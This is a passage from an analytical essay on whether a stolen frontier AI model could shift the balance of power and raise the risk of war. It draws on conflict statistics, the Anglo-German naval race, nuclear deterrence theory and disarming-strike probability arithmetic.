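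*The Balance of Power and War* reports that the available measures of power correlate strongly, so switching between them is unlikely to make a large difference. That may be true of most studies, but Carroll and Kenkel's reversal shows that the choice of measure can matter for the question at issue here. Their method can't estimate how much AI adds to a state's chance of winning, because none of the disputes it was trained on involved anything like today's models.

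Distance is another problem for the ratio. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding described a "loss-of-strength gradient", meaning that a state can use less of its strength the farther it has to send its forces. *Power, Parity, and Place* argues that researchers who overlook this effect misjudge the relationship between relative power and conflict.

Suppose the leader has a strength of 100 at home and loses 5 per cent of its remaining strength with every 1,000 kilometres. At 10,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from California to Taiwan, its strength is 100 × 0.95^10 ≈ 60. A challenger with a strength of 60 fighting near its own coast is already the leader's equal there, although a table of national capabilities would put the pair well short of parity. If a stolen model raised the challenger's strength to 67, the challenger would have a local lead of about 12 per cent.

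AI also complicates the loss-of-strength gradient, because a cyberattack loses almost no force over 10,000 kilometres. The leader's AI might therefore be one of the few advantages it could use in full near the challenger's coast. Losing that advantage could matter more in a war over Taiwan than the change in national totals of capability suggests.

### Annual data and sudden jumps

The standard capability data have one entry per country per year. If a leader whose model was stolen regains its full advantage in seven months, the whole episode could fall between two entries, even if the index counted AI.

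National power changes slowly, so most of the pairs of states Gibler studied had been equal, or unequal, for a long time. His failure to find an effect of parity is therefore much less reassuring about a sudden theft of AI capability.

The same limit applies to studies that do find an effect. In most of Weede's pairs with a ten-to-one gap, the gap was stable and the governments had years to get used to it. A weak state with an overwhelmingly strong neighbour may have learned not to pick fights. A state that has just risen from that position to 40 per cent of its neighbour's strength might behave quite differently from one that has been at 40 per cent for decades.

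A better test would track pairs of states before and after a sudden jump in military capability, such as a large arms delivery or the arrival of a new weapon, and compare them with similar pairs that had no jump. The results would still be hard to interpret, because governments buy weapons when they expect trouble, so a war that followed an arms delivery might have happened without it.

### How much to believe

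More data would help, but great-power wars are too rare to supply them. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, puts the average at one great-power war a decade over the past five centuries, with the frequency falling over time. That would make about 50 wars, many of them fought between monarchs before industrial economies existed.

The table shows how the precision of an estimate depends on the number of conflicts. The figures are for a researcher who has equal numbers of dyad-years with and without parity, finds the same number of conflicts in each group, and can treat every conflict as independent. The last column gives the 95 per cent range for the conflict rate at parity divided by the rate without it.

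| Evidence | Conflicts | True effect of parity could be anywhere from |
|---|---|---|
| A small set of great-power wars | 10 | 0.29 to 3.5 times |
| One great-power war a decade for five centuries | 50 | 0.57 to 1.7 times |
| All interstate wars, 1823–2003 | 95 | 0.67 to 1.5 times |
| Disputes in the Cold War data | 892 | 0.88 to 1.1 times |

With ten wars, a researcher who found no difference between parity and preponderance still couldn't rule out that parity tripled the risk of war or cut it by two-thirds. The range in the last row is much narrower, but most disputes involve no war and most pairs of states aren't great-power rivals. Researchers can therefore get a precise answer about minor disputes but only a vague one about great-power wars. The true ranges are also wider than these, because real conflicts influence one another.

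This evidence supports perhaps 60 or 65 per cent confidence that parity is somewhat more dangerous than a large lead for great powers that are already quarrelling. Moul's result is the main reason to go above half. The results of Weede, Bremer, Oneal and Russett, and Reiter and Stam give some support, though Weede's and Bremer's mainly concern overwhelming leads. Gibler's null result and the poor performance of the capability ratio are good reasons not to go much higher. There is perhaps a 15 per cent chance that parity makes war between great powers less likely, and the remaining 20 to 25 per cent is the chance that the difference is too small to matter.

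These estimates are judgements, and a specialist might put any of them ten or fifteen points higher or lower. Confidence that a stolen model would raise the risk of war should be lower than 60 per cent, because the theft might not change aggregate power enough for any of these findings to apply. If two great powers had a 2 per cent chance of war in the next decade and parity raised the odds by half, the chance would become about 3 per cent. Because a war could kill millions of people, that extra percentage point would justify spending heavily on security to prevent a theft, but it would be a very poor reason to attack a rival after one.

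## The Anglo-German naval race

Statistics on thousands of disputes leave out what governments knew and feared while a gap in power was closing. One of the best-documented cases is the race between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War. Britain led at sea, Germany was the challenger, and both expected battleships to matter enormously in any war between them. Midway through the race, a new type of ship made nearly every existing battleship obsolescent, including Britain's, which gave Germany nearly a fresh start.

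### A fleet two-thirds as strong

Alfred von Tirpitz, who took charge of the German naval office in 1897, saw Britain as Germany's most dangerous enemy. In March 1898 the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, passed a navy law that provided for 19 high-seas battleships, according to the history website Weapons and Warfare. A second law in 1900 doubled that number.

Tirpitz planned to deter Britain with a smaller fleet. In a memo of February 1900, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The “Risk Fleet”* (1900), his staff calculated that the first law would give Germany a battle fleet one-third as strong as Britain's, and the second would raise this to two-thirds. Britain could probably still win a war at sea, but Tirpitz thought it would not risk one because it would lose too many ships.

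A simple model of battle, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the war, shows why the ratio mattered so much. If the ships are equally good and the fleets fight to the finish, the stronger fleet loses a share of its ships equal to

1 − √(1 − *r*²),

where *r* is the size of the weaker fleet divided by the size of the stronger. With *r* at one-third, Britain would lose about 6 per cent of its fleet. With *r* at two-thirds, it would lose about 25 per cent.

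Losing a quarter of the fleet would have been dangerous because Britain had other rivals. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* explains that the British public trusted in a "two-power standard", under which the Royal Navy was to have more modern battleships and battlecruisers than the next two naval powers combined. A victory over Germany could have left Britain too weak to face France and Russia. Tirpitz also hoped this risk would make Britain accept Germany as an equal global empire, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). That aim makes Germany a good candidate for a dissatisfied challenger.

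Tirpitz's staff thought Britain could not keep its lead. It had so many ageing ships that by 1920 it would have to replace nearly three times the tonnage of the German fleet planned under the first law, and it already struggled to recruit sailors. But Britain found the money and the crews. It also settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, while Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet in 1904–05. After that, no third navy was likely to take advantage of British losses.

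### The Dreadnought

The Royal Navy completed HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906. The ship had ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. Older battleships could neither outshoot nor outrun it. Britain built the 18,000-ton ship in only 12 months, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race*.

Britain had the most to lose from the change. From 1897 to 1906 it laid down 27 battleships and 35 armoured cruisers of the older types, while Germany laid down 18 and 6. None of these ships would be much use in a battle between dreadnoughts, the name given to all ships of the new type.

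Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, pushed the design through anyway. The United States and Japan were already working on battleships with more big guns, so another country might have got the head start if Britain had held back. In a letter to King Edward VII, listed in Fisher's *Memories*, he claimed that the *Dreadnought* had paralysed Germany. The ship did at least make Tirpitz's programme much more expensive. Each German battleship now cost about 50% more than before, and Germany had to widen the Kiel Canal, which its fleet used to move between the Baltic and the North Sea.

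The table includes battlecruisers among the dreadnoughts and gives the number of ships in each year's building programme. The spending figures for the last two years are estimates.

| Financial year | New British ships | New German ships | German running total as a percentage of British | British naval spending (£m) | German naval spending (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 37.2 | 11.3 |
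| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 | 29% | 34.6 | 12.0 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 32.7 | 14.2 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 | 75% | 33.5 | 16.5 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 | 65% | 36.1 | 20.1 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 | 68% | 41.1 | 20.8 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 | 70% | 43.1 | 22.0 |
| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 | 68% | 45.6 | 22.6 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 | 67% | 47.0 | 22.9 |

Germany caught up quickly at first, partly because a new German navy law in 1908 raised the building rate to four ships a year and partly because Britain, to save money, had cut naval spending by a fifth between 1904–05 and 1907–08. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, insisted that the 1908 law had not increased the planned number of ships, since it only shortened the time before Germany replaced old ones. This was true but misleading, because replacing old ships sooner meant building dreadnoughts sooner.

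Germany reached parity with Britain in spending on new warships for two years, but never in the number of ships. In 1908–09 and 1909–10 it set aside about 90 per cent as much as Britain for new warships, up from 42 per cent in 1905–06. By 1911–12 the figure had fallen to about two-thirds.

The table leaves out three ships that Australia, New Zealand and the Malay States paid for. Including them would lower the final ratio from 67 to 62 per cent. At the outbreak of war Britain had 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction and Germany had 26, or 58 per cent as many. Tirpitz came fairly close to the two-thirds ratio he had wanted, at least in the newest ships, but Britain still went to war with Germany in 1914.

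### The scare of 1909

In late 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, learned that Germany had ordered ships ahead of its published timetable. Britain expected to have 18 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Depending on how officials read the reports, Germany might by then be clearly behind, level or ahead.

| Estimate for spring 1912 | German dreadnoughts | As a percentage of Britain's expected 18 |
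|---|---|---|
| Published timetable | 13 | 72% |
| Reports of early building are true | 17 | 94% |
| Germany keeps building early | 21 | 117% |
| What Germany actually had | 10 | 56% |

Seligmann traces where the reports came from. Britain's naval attaché in Berlin heard that shipyards had received contracts and were collecting materials about six months early. Trevor Dawson of the arms company Vickers also gathered intelligence for the Admiralty. He could not get into a shipyard in Danzig, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw a battleship's keel on a slipway that should have held another ship. He also reported that Krupp, which made Germany's heavy guns, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for half a year's work, about as much as all the main British arms companies used in a year.

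The reports were largely correct. In March 1909 Tirpitz admitted that he had promised two contracts early, he said to get a better price. But neither ship entered service early. Officials in London had wrongly assumed that Germany would finish ships early if it started them early, and they had greatly overestimated how fast it could build them. A large German warship still took 36 to 40 months to build. The officials knew how good the German shipyards and gun factories were, but seem to have overlooked the German navy's slow procurement and late deliveries of armour.

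Seligmann has good evidence that the Admiralty's leaders believed what they said about the threat, though some historians have suspected them of exaggerating it to get more money. The prime minister had chosen Reginald McKenna to run the Admiralty partly because he expected him to resist naval spending. An internal Admiralty publication still listed the early contracts as fact in 1913, long after the scare was over.

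The government eventually ordered eight dreadnoughts for 1909–10. If it had ordered four, as ministers who wanted to save money preferred, Germany's running total would have reached 81 per cent of Britain's, just over the conventional threshold for parity. Britain might have made up the difference later. But an incorrect forecast of German parity may have prevented a brief period of real parity in ships ordered.

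### Fear of a surprise attack

German officials had their own scare, which began earlier. In late 1904 Fisher apparently suggested to Edward VII that the Royal Navy should seize the German fleet at Kiel. The king is supposed to have replied that Fisher must be mad. The minister in charge of the navy thought Fisher meant it, but the Admiralty's records show no sign that anyone studied such an attack, so Fisher may have been trying to frighten Berlin. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior naval minister, added to the alarm by saying that the navy would strike before the enemy had time to read that war had been declared.

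Germans feared that Britain would attack their fleet as it had attacked Denmark's. In 1807 Britain had bombarded Copenhagen and seized the neutral Danes' ships to keep them from Napoleon. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) describes the resulting "Copenhagen complex" as a regular theme in German popular culture. The Kaiser shared the fear, and discussed occupying Denmark in a war with Britain to keep British ships out of the Baltic.

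Britain never attacked Germany, although it had a good opportunity. Tirpitz himself thought that Britain could have gone to war without risk in 1905. The simple version of balance-of-power theory has difficulty explaining this, because it predicts that war is more likely when one side can win easily. Theories of preventive war can explain it better. Britain could keep its lead by spending more, which was much cheaper than fighting, and sinking the German fleet would not have stopped Germany from building another.

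The threats may have made the race worse. Tirpitz recalled that the Kaiser and others pressed him in 1905–06 to expand the fleet much faster, and that he offered to resign over it. He was defending his own record, so he may have overstated his moderation. But a public that expected a surprise attack would naturally have wanted a larger navy.

### The Haldane mission and the turn to the army

In February 1912 Britain sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin to explore a deal. Tirpitz was preparing another navy law, which would keep three battle squadrons constantly in service instead of two and add three ships over twenty years. After the talks Germany cut the three ships to two, but the governments reached no agreement.

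The 1914-1918-online article blames both sides, since neither would accept a deal that put it at a disadvantage and Tirpitz could block any compromise in Berlin. Yet their preferred ratios were close. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, who now ran the Admiralty, said that Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany. Germany would then have 62.5 per cent of Britain's number, compared with the 67 per cent Tirpitz had wanted. A larger obstacle was that Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a war on the continent. Britain offered only a promise not to join any unprovoked attack on Germany, because it feared that a broader promise would let Germany defeat France.

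Germany was also running short of money for ships. The British government raised taxes in its "People's Budget" of 1909, even though this caused a constitutional crisis, but German governments found it much harder to raise new revenue. Army expansion then took priority in Germany. Laws in 1912 and 1913 enlarged the army, the second by more than 100,000 men. Naval spending fell from over half of army spending in 1911 to about a third in 1913.

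The Churchill Archives Centre says that by 1913 Britain was ahead in the race and its relations with Germany were considerably better. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that naval competition led steadily towards war. If it had, war would have been more likely in 1909 or 1912 than in 1914.

### Did the race cause the war?

Historians who give the race a large role usually argue that it divided Europe into hostile camps. Paul Kennedy, for example, put the German fleet near the centre of the growing antagonism between Britain and Germany. On this view, Britain moved towards France and Russia because Germany was building a fleet against it, so a war that began in the Balkans was likely to involve Britain.

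Other historians, including Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert, think the Royal Navy worried more about France and Russia for much of this period. The 1914-1918-online article supports part of their case, since it finds that Germany became a primary concern in British naval planning only after 1906. If so, fear of the German fleet is a weaker explanation for Britain's 1904 agreement with France, although it could still explain why the two countries grew closer afterwards.

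Dirk Bönker takes a middle position in his 1914-1918-online article. He concludes that the race did not cause the decision to go to war in 1914, but that it left both countries hostile and distrustful. He also argues that losing the race made German leaders panic about their country's future as a world power, and that this panic was a necessary condition for the risks they took that July. This last claim seems less certain than the others, because Germany's leaders had reason enough to panic about Russia and might well have acted the same way if Germany had never built a large fleet.

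Russia was expanding its army and railways. In the spring of 1914, according to the German foreign minister's later recollection, the chief of the German general staff urged a preventive war while Germany could still win. On 29 July, the German chancellor tried to keep Britain neutral by promising not to annex any French territory in Europe. This effort to avoid fighting Britain suggests that displacing it was not Germany's main aim.

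### Which theory fits?

Power transition theory fits the case only if national output is the measure of power. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Germany's output was about 88 per cent of Britain's in 1900 and 106 per cent in 1913. By then Germany was also making more than twice as much steel as Britain. On these figures, Germany was a challenger that overtook the leader and then fought it. A researcher who counted dreadnoughts instead would find that Britain kept a clear lead.

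In the master's thesis *Taking Strategic Interactions Seriously*, Henripin (2007) argues that the war was fundamentally a German challenge to the British-led order. Germany's demand for a larger place in the world is good evidence of dissatisfaction, but it does not explain why the war started when it did, or why Germany attacked in the east and west while its battle fleet mostly stayed in port. Copeland's reading, in which Germany was declining relative to Russia, explains the timing better.

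At a meeting in December 1912, the chief of the general staff urged an early war, but Tirpitz asked for an eighteen-month delay because the wider Kiel Canal was not ready. The army expected to lose ground to Russia, while the navy still hoped to catch up with Britain. Copeland would predict this disagreement, although a single meeting is not much evidence.

The naval race is not a test of the balance-of-power claim that equality deters war, because the British and German fleets were never equal. The opposing alliances were much closer to equal on land, and they went to war.

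### What a stolen model would change

A new way of training AI could make an AI leader's older models nearly worthless, much as the *Dreadnought* devalued Britain's older battleships. But the leader would keep more of its advantage than Britain did, because a new model can usually run on existing chips, while no shipyard could cheaply turn an old battleship into a dreadnought.

An intelligence agency today might also repeat the mistake behind the 1909 scare. It might see a rival buying unusual numbers of chips, as Dawson saw Krupp buying nickel, and overlook whatever was slowing the rival down. The 1909 scare ended because by 1912 Britain could count Germany's ships, but a government that feared a rival's secret model might never get such clear evidence.

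The naval race differs most from AI theft in how long copying takes. Germany adopted the dreadnought design soon after Britain revealed it, but its first two dreadnoughts entered service only in late 1909, nearly three years after Britain's first, which gave Britain time to build more ships. A thief with enough chips could run a stolen model within days, so the victim might have no time to respond before the gap in models closed.

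A thief without enough chips would be in a position more like Germany's in 1906. It would have the design but still need years of construction to match the leader. The leader could use those years to build more data centres, as Britain did to build more ships. Whether the leader stayed ahead would then depend on how much each government was willing and able to spend, which also decided the naval race.

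## Whether nuclear weapons make parity irrelevant

Germany lost the First World War with nearly all its cities intact. Neither the United States nor China could count on its cities surviving a nuclear war, even if it struck first. Many scholars therefore conclude that the balance of power, including any change a stolen AI model makes to it, no longer affects whether such states fight a major war.

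### The nuclear revolution

Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz made the best-known versions of this argument, which has four premises:

1. Each side has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear forces would survive any attack to do unacceptable damage in return.
2. Neither side can stop the surviving weapons from reaching its cities.
3. The damage would outweigh anything a government could gain from the war.
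4. Both governments know all this.

If all four premises hold, neither side can win an all-out war, so neither should start one. Extra tanks, factories or AI models make no difference unless they undermine one of the premises.

In Powell's bargaining model, a state never prefers war, whatever the balance of power, if the harm it would suffer from fighting outweighs the value of everything at stake. For either side, the harm from a full nuclear exchange over Taiwan would surely outweigh the value of Taiwan.

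James Fearon applies the argument to advanced AI in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. His main example is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. It can still deter an invasion without help from a major ally, and the United States has not managed to make it give up its weapons.

Fearon doesn't claim that nuclear powers never fight. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

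### Objections to the argument

Power transition theorists deny that nuclear weapons kept the peace during the Cold War. The Soviet economy was never much more than half the size of America's, so Organski and Kugler's theory predicts peace between the two countries even without nuclear weapons. In 1984 Kugler reported that nuclear-armed states had no clear advantage in the most serious international crises, and that conventional strength predicted the outcomes better.

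Frank Zagare, who has written with Kugler, also attacks the logic. He argues that a government whose cities are in ruins gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, so its threat to retaliate may not be credible. He adds that if the destructiveness of nuclear war were enough to keep the peace, giving the bomb to more states would make war rarer. Zagare considers this conclusion absurd, but Waltz largely accepted it. The credibility argument seems weaker than it first appears, because an attacker would have to be almost certain that its victim would not retaliate out of anger or on standing orders.

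Either nuclear deterrence or America's much larger economy could explain why the United States and the Soviet Union didn't go to war during the Cold War. China has been a better test since the mid-2010s, when its price-adjusted GDP passed America's. The decade without war since then is consistent with nuclear deterrence, but half of the cases Organski and Kugler studied in which one power overtook another also stayed peaceful.

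Keir Lieber and Daryl Press doubt the first premise. In 2006 they warned that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, because the United States might soon be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a surprise attack. They renewed the warning in 2023, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*.

Matthew Kroenig accepts that retaliation would be terrible but thinks its scale still matters, because a state that would lose two cities can take more risks in a crisis than one that would lose twenty. In a 2013 study, he found that nuclear powers with more warheads than their opponents won crises more often. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that American policy has long followed this "damage limitation" approach, though it has less support among academics. If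 Kroenig is right, AI could shift the balance between nuclear powers well before it let either disarm the other.

### What nuclear pairs have done

The statistical evidence for a nuclear peace once looked overwhelming. Rauchhaus's 2009 estimates implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. In *Separation and Rare Events*, Beiser-McGrath (2020) reports that Rauchhaus's data contain no wars in the 805 dyad-years in which both states had nuclear weapons, and 62 wars in about 454,800 other dyad-years.

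If nuclear weapons made no difference and nuclear-armed pairs fought at the same rate as other pairs, their 805 dyad-years would produce only 0.11 wars, with a 90 per cent chance of none. But most of the other pairs are countries like Bolivia and Nepal, which have nothing to fight about. Nobody knows how often nuclear-armed rivals would have fought without these weapons. If the rate were one war in every 100 dyad-years, they should have had about eight wars, and the absence of any would be striking. If it were one in every 1,000, there would still be a 45 per cent chance of no wars.

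The choice of statistical method can reverse the result. A standard correction for categories with no cases here amounts to adding half a case to each category. War then looks about 4.5 times as common between nuclear powers as between other states (Beiser-McGrath's rounded figures give six times). Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used methods they considered more suitable and found no significant difference in wars or low-level conflict.

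The count of zero wars between nuclear-armed states is also fragile. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops secretly crossed the line dividing Kashmir near Kargil. India drove them back over about two months but kept its forces on its side of the line. About 1,000 soldiers died, enough for the Correlates of War project to list the fighting as a war. Adding this one war to Rauchhaus's 805 dyad-years would make the war rate for nuclear pairs nine times the rate for other pairs.

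It is hard to say how far nuclear weapons encouraged Pakistan. E-International Relations' *At The Brink of Nuclear War* traces the operation partly to Pakistan's humiliation when India captured mountain passes in the same region, years before the two countries' nuclear tests in 1998.

Nuclear powers have fought at other times too. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed over a river island in March 1969, less than five years after China's first nuclear test. China's nuclear force was still small enough that the Soviet Union might have destroyed it, so the clash is a poor test of what happens when both sides can retaliate. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire for four days. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood (2026) expects nuclear weapons to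 keep India and Pakistan from all-out war over territory but thinks another terrorist attack could start more fighting.

India's economy is roughly ten times the size of Pakistan's. India's large conventional military advantage didn't prevent the fighting in 1999 or 2025, though nuclear weapons probably helped to limit the fighting.

### Room for smaller wars

Nuclear stability may make smaller wars more likely. In Trager's (2024) model, from *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, conventional war is much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. A government that fears any fight could turn nuclear has good reason to avoid fighting at all. A limited war looks safer if both sides feel sure that neither would use nuclear weapons first. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear-armed states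 were significantly more likely than other pairs to engage in indirect conflict.

In an earlier example, a leak meant that the challenger could expect to gain 0.05 of the total benefits from a conventional war. If nuclear war would cost it twenty times the value of whatever the two states were contesting, a risk of escalation of

0.05 / 20 = 0.25 per cent

would cancel the gain. The leak could therefore tempt the challenger to fight only if it put the risk of escalation below 1 in 400.

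A stronger conventional force might reduce that risk by ending the war sooner. In the model in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, conventional forces affect how long a war lasts as well as who is likely to win, and a shorter war leaves less time for a nuclear accident. The nuclear era is more peaceful in this model, but the wars that do happen may be more aggressive and decisive. AI that seemed to make a quick victory possible would be dangerous for the same reason, particularly if it could not deliver one.

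### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

The nuclear revolution argument would fail if AI let one state destroy nearly all of another's nuclear weapons before the second state could fire them. A simple hypothetical case is an attack on 100 mobile missile launchers, with the same chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
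|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would almost certainly face retaliation. Even at 99.9 per cent, it would have about a one in ten chance of losing at least one city, assuming any surviving missile could get through.

According to Arms Control Today, China has recently added 350 launchers to its land-based forces, on top of about 140 older ones, though its warheads number only in the low 600s. Many of the new silos may be empty, but an attacker unsure which ones held missiles would have to hit them all. With 490 targets, a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one gives only a 61 per cent chance of destroying them all.

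Missile defence could make up for an imperfect attack. If the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers, and its defences stop 80 per cent of the missiles fired by those that survive, each launcher has a 1 per cent chance of getting a missile through. The defences raise the chance that no missile gets through from 0.6 to 37 per cent. Moderate progress in several areas could therefore be as dangerous as a breakthrough in one.

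All these figures assume that the attacks on different launchers succeed or fail independently, but a decoy that fooled the attacker's AI once might fool it a hundred times. In the extreme case, the attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying every launcher and a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. Five launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 per cent to 95 per cent.

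Shared causes of failure also limit how sure an attacker can be. If it has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, but there is a 10 per cent chance that some common flaw ruins the whole attack, the chance of no survivors falls from 90 to 81 per cent. More accurate missiles can't raise that chance above 90 per cent. The attacker would struggle to estimate the risk of a common flaw because it can't rehearse the attack on the real launchers.

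### Hiding, shooting down and cutting off

Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide without noticing each other. AI might detect faint signs of them by combining sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of wakes. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that navies can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. An attacker would have to find every submarine at once, because any it missed could carry as many as 200 warheads.

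These defences have sometimes been weak. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy doesn't think the advantage was ever enough for a disarming strike.

AI seems better suited to finding mobile launchers on land, because states already have more satellite images than analysts can examine. Defenders could respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, building decoys or driving faster. Missile defence looks harder still, because an interceptor must hit a warhead travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

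The networks that carry launch orders may be the weakest point, given how much AI has improved at hacking. A cyberattack could delay retaliation while the attacker searched for launchers. But an intruder can't test its software on the real network without risking discovery. Even breaking the network may not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for use if the country has been destroyed.

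Fearon thinks that countermeasures like these would work even against superintelligence, and that a state would not need equally good AI to use them. No AI could predict where a launcher will go if its commander decides by tossing a coin. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, America, Russia and China could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. If missile defence became perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities.

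Some of these remedies would preserve deterrence by making the world more dangerous. A government that found a hidden bomb in one of its ports might reasonably think an attack had begun. Fearon accepts that restoring a threatened deterrent could bring new risks.

Ukraine showed in June 2025 that smuggling can work. It hid drones in trucks near Russian air bases, then used them to destroy at least ten bombers and damage 41 aircraft in total, according to Ukrainian assessments cited in Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*. Fearon uses the attack to support his argument, but it also shows that cheap conventional weapons can destroy part of a nuclear force. Russia could still have retaliated with its missiles and submarines.

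### Could AI outrun the countermeasures?

Others expect a lead in AI to overcome nuclear deterrence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks the leader's military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

Pimpale (2026) makes the most concrete case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a disarming strike has always been possible in principle but far too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the engineering and paperwork that make weapons expensive, cutting their cost by a factor of ten. The country leading in AI could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Very accurate low-yield warheads might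 also reduce the deaths from a first strike to tens of thousands, which could make leaders less reluctant to order one.

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. AI then cuts the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000, which makes defence much cheaper than attack. A tenfold cut would bring it only to $1 million, the same as the missile. If the other side had equally good AI, perhaps because it had stolen the leader's, the cost of its missiles would also fall tenfold, to $100,000, and the attacker would regain its original ten-to-one advantage. Chips and factories would still limit how many missiles it could build.

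Speed may be a bigger threat than cost. In *AI and International Security*, OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, submarines would face sensors not expected until about 2130. This is a thought experiment, and new sensors would still need testing at sea, but the United States is building submarines to serve for decades.

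Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than the threatened state can adapt. A rival would see thousands of new interceptors or sensors and have time to respond, but it might not notice that the leader had become much better at analysing its existing satellite images. The leader's generals would still have to persuade a president to risk the country's cities on software that nobody had tested in a nuclear war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that would be hard, but say a sudden leap in AI could change their assessment.

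Rendall and colleagues doubt that listing countermeasures can settle whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They suggest that humans speculating about this might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The analogy is a reason to be cautious about Fearon's conclusion, but it does not support a confident prediction that deterrence will fail.

### When a leak would matter

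If both states can retaliate before and after a theft, the stolen model should hardly change the chance that either starts an all-out war, even if it takes the challenger past the 80 per cent line. The United States and China are probably in this position in 2026.

A leak would matter much more if the leader were close to being able to disarm the challenger. The challenger could run the stolen model on satellite images of its own launchers, find out which decoys it mistook for launchers, and hide the real ones better. That would take far fewer chips than matching the leader's AI across the whole economy. The theft would then make a disarming strike less likely to succeed, as balance-of-power theorists would hope. A leader that discovered the theft might be tempted to strike before the challenger finished hiding its launchers, but it would also have less reason to trust its plan for the strike.

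The stolen model could instead threaten the leader's own ability to retaliate, most plausibly by exposing flaws in its command networks. The leader might respond by letting junior officers launch missiles or by preparing to fire as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. Either change would make an accidental war more likely, even if the threat was imaginary. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they are confident in their second-strike forces. The same theft could therefore be more dangerous for a state with a few exposed missiles than for one with a dozen submarines at sea.

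The conventional balance keeps much of its importance in conflicts short of all-out war. Fearon thinks AI could help a state seize territory that its rival doesn't consider vital, and gives the example of China using better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A stolen model that improved China's targeting could make such an attack more tempting if Beijing expected the war to stay conventional. Washington might try to deter it by threatening to escalate, but China probably cares more about Taiwan than the United States does, which would make that threat harder to believe.

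## Whether a lasting lead would keep the peace

A leading state that fears parity could try to stay so far ahead that no rival comes close. The United States had roughly that kind of lead after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and several AI policy proposals aim to preserve or restore it.

### The case for one dominant power

In the 1990s most scholars expected American dominance to be short and conflict-prone. Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that it would be durable and peaceful. Great powers had often fought over which of them would lead, but no rival could now hope to win that contest. A huge lead also removes the doubt about relative strength that Blainey blamed for wars. If everyone knows the side the leader backs will win, smaller states have less reason to test their strength. Wohlforth added in a later article, *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and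 Great Power War*, that people care about rank for its own sake, so a clear ranking leaves them less to quarrel about.

The argument depended on a lead in every major element of power, which the United States had for a while. Around 2011 it accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending, and its ocean-going navy was stronger than all the others combined.

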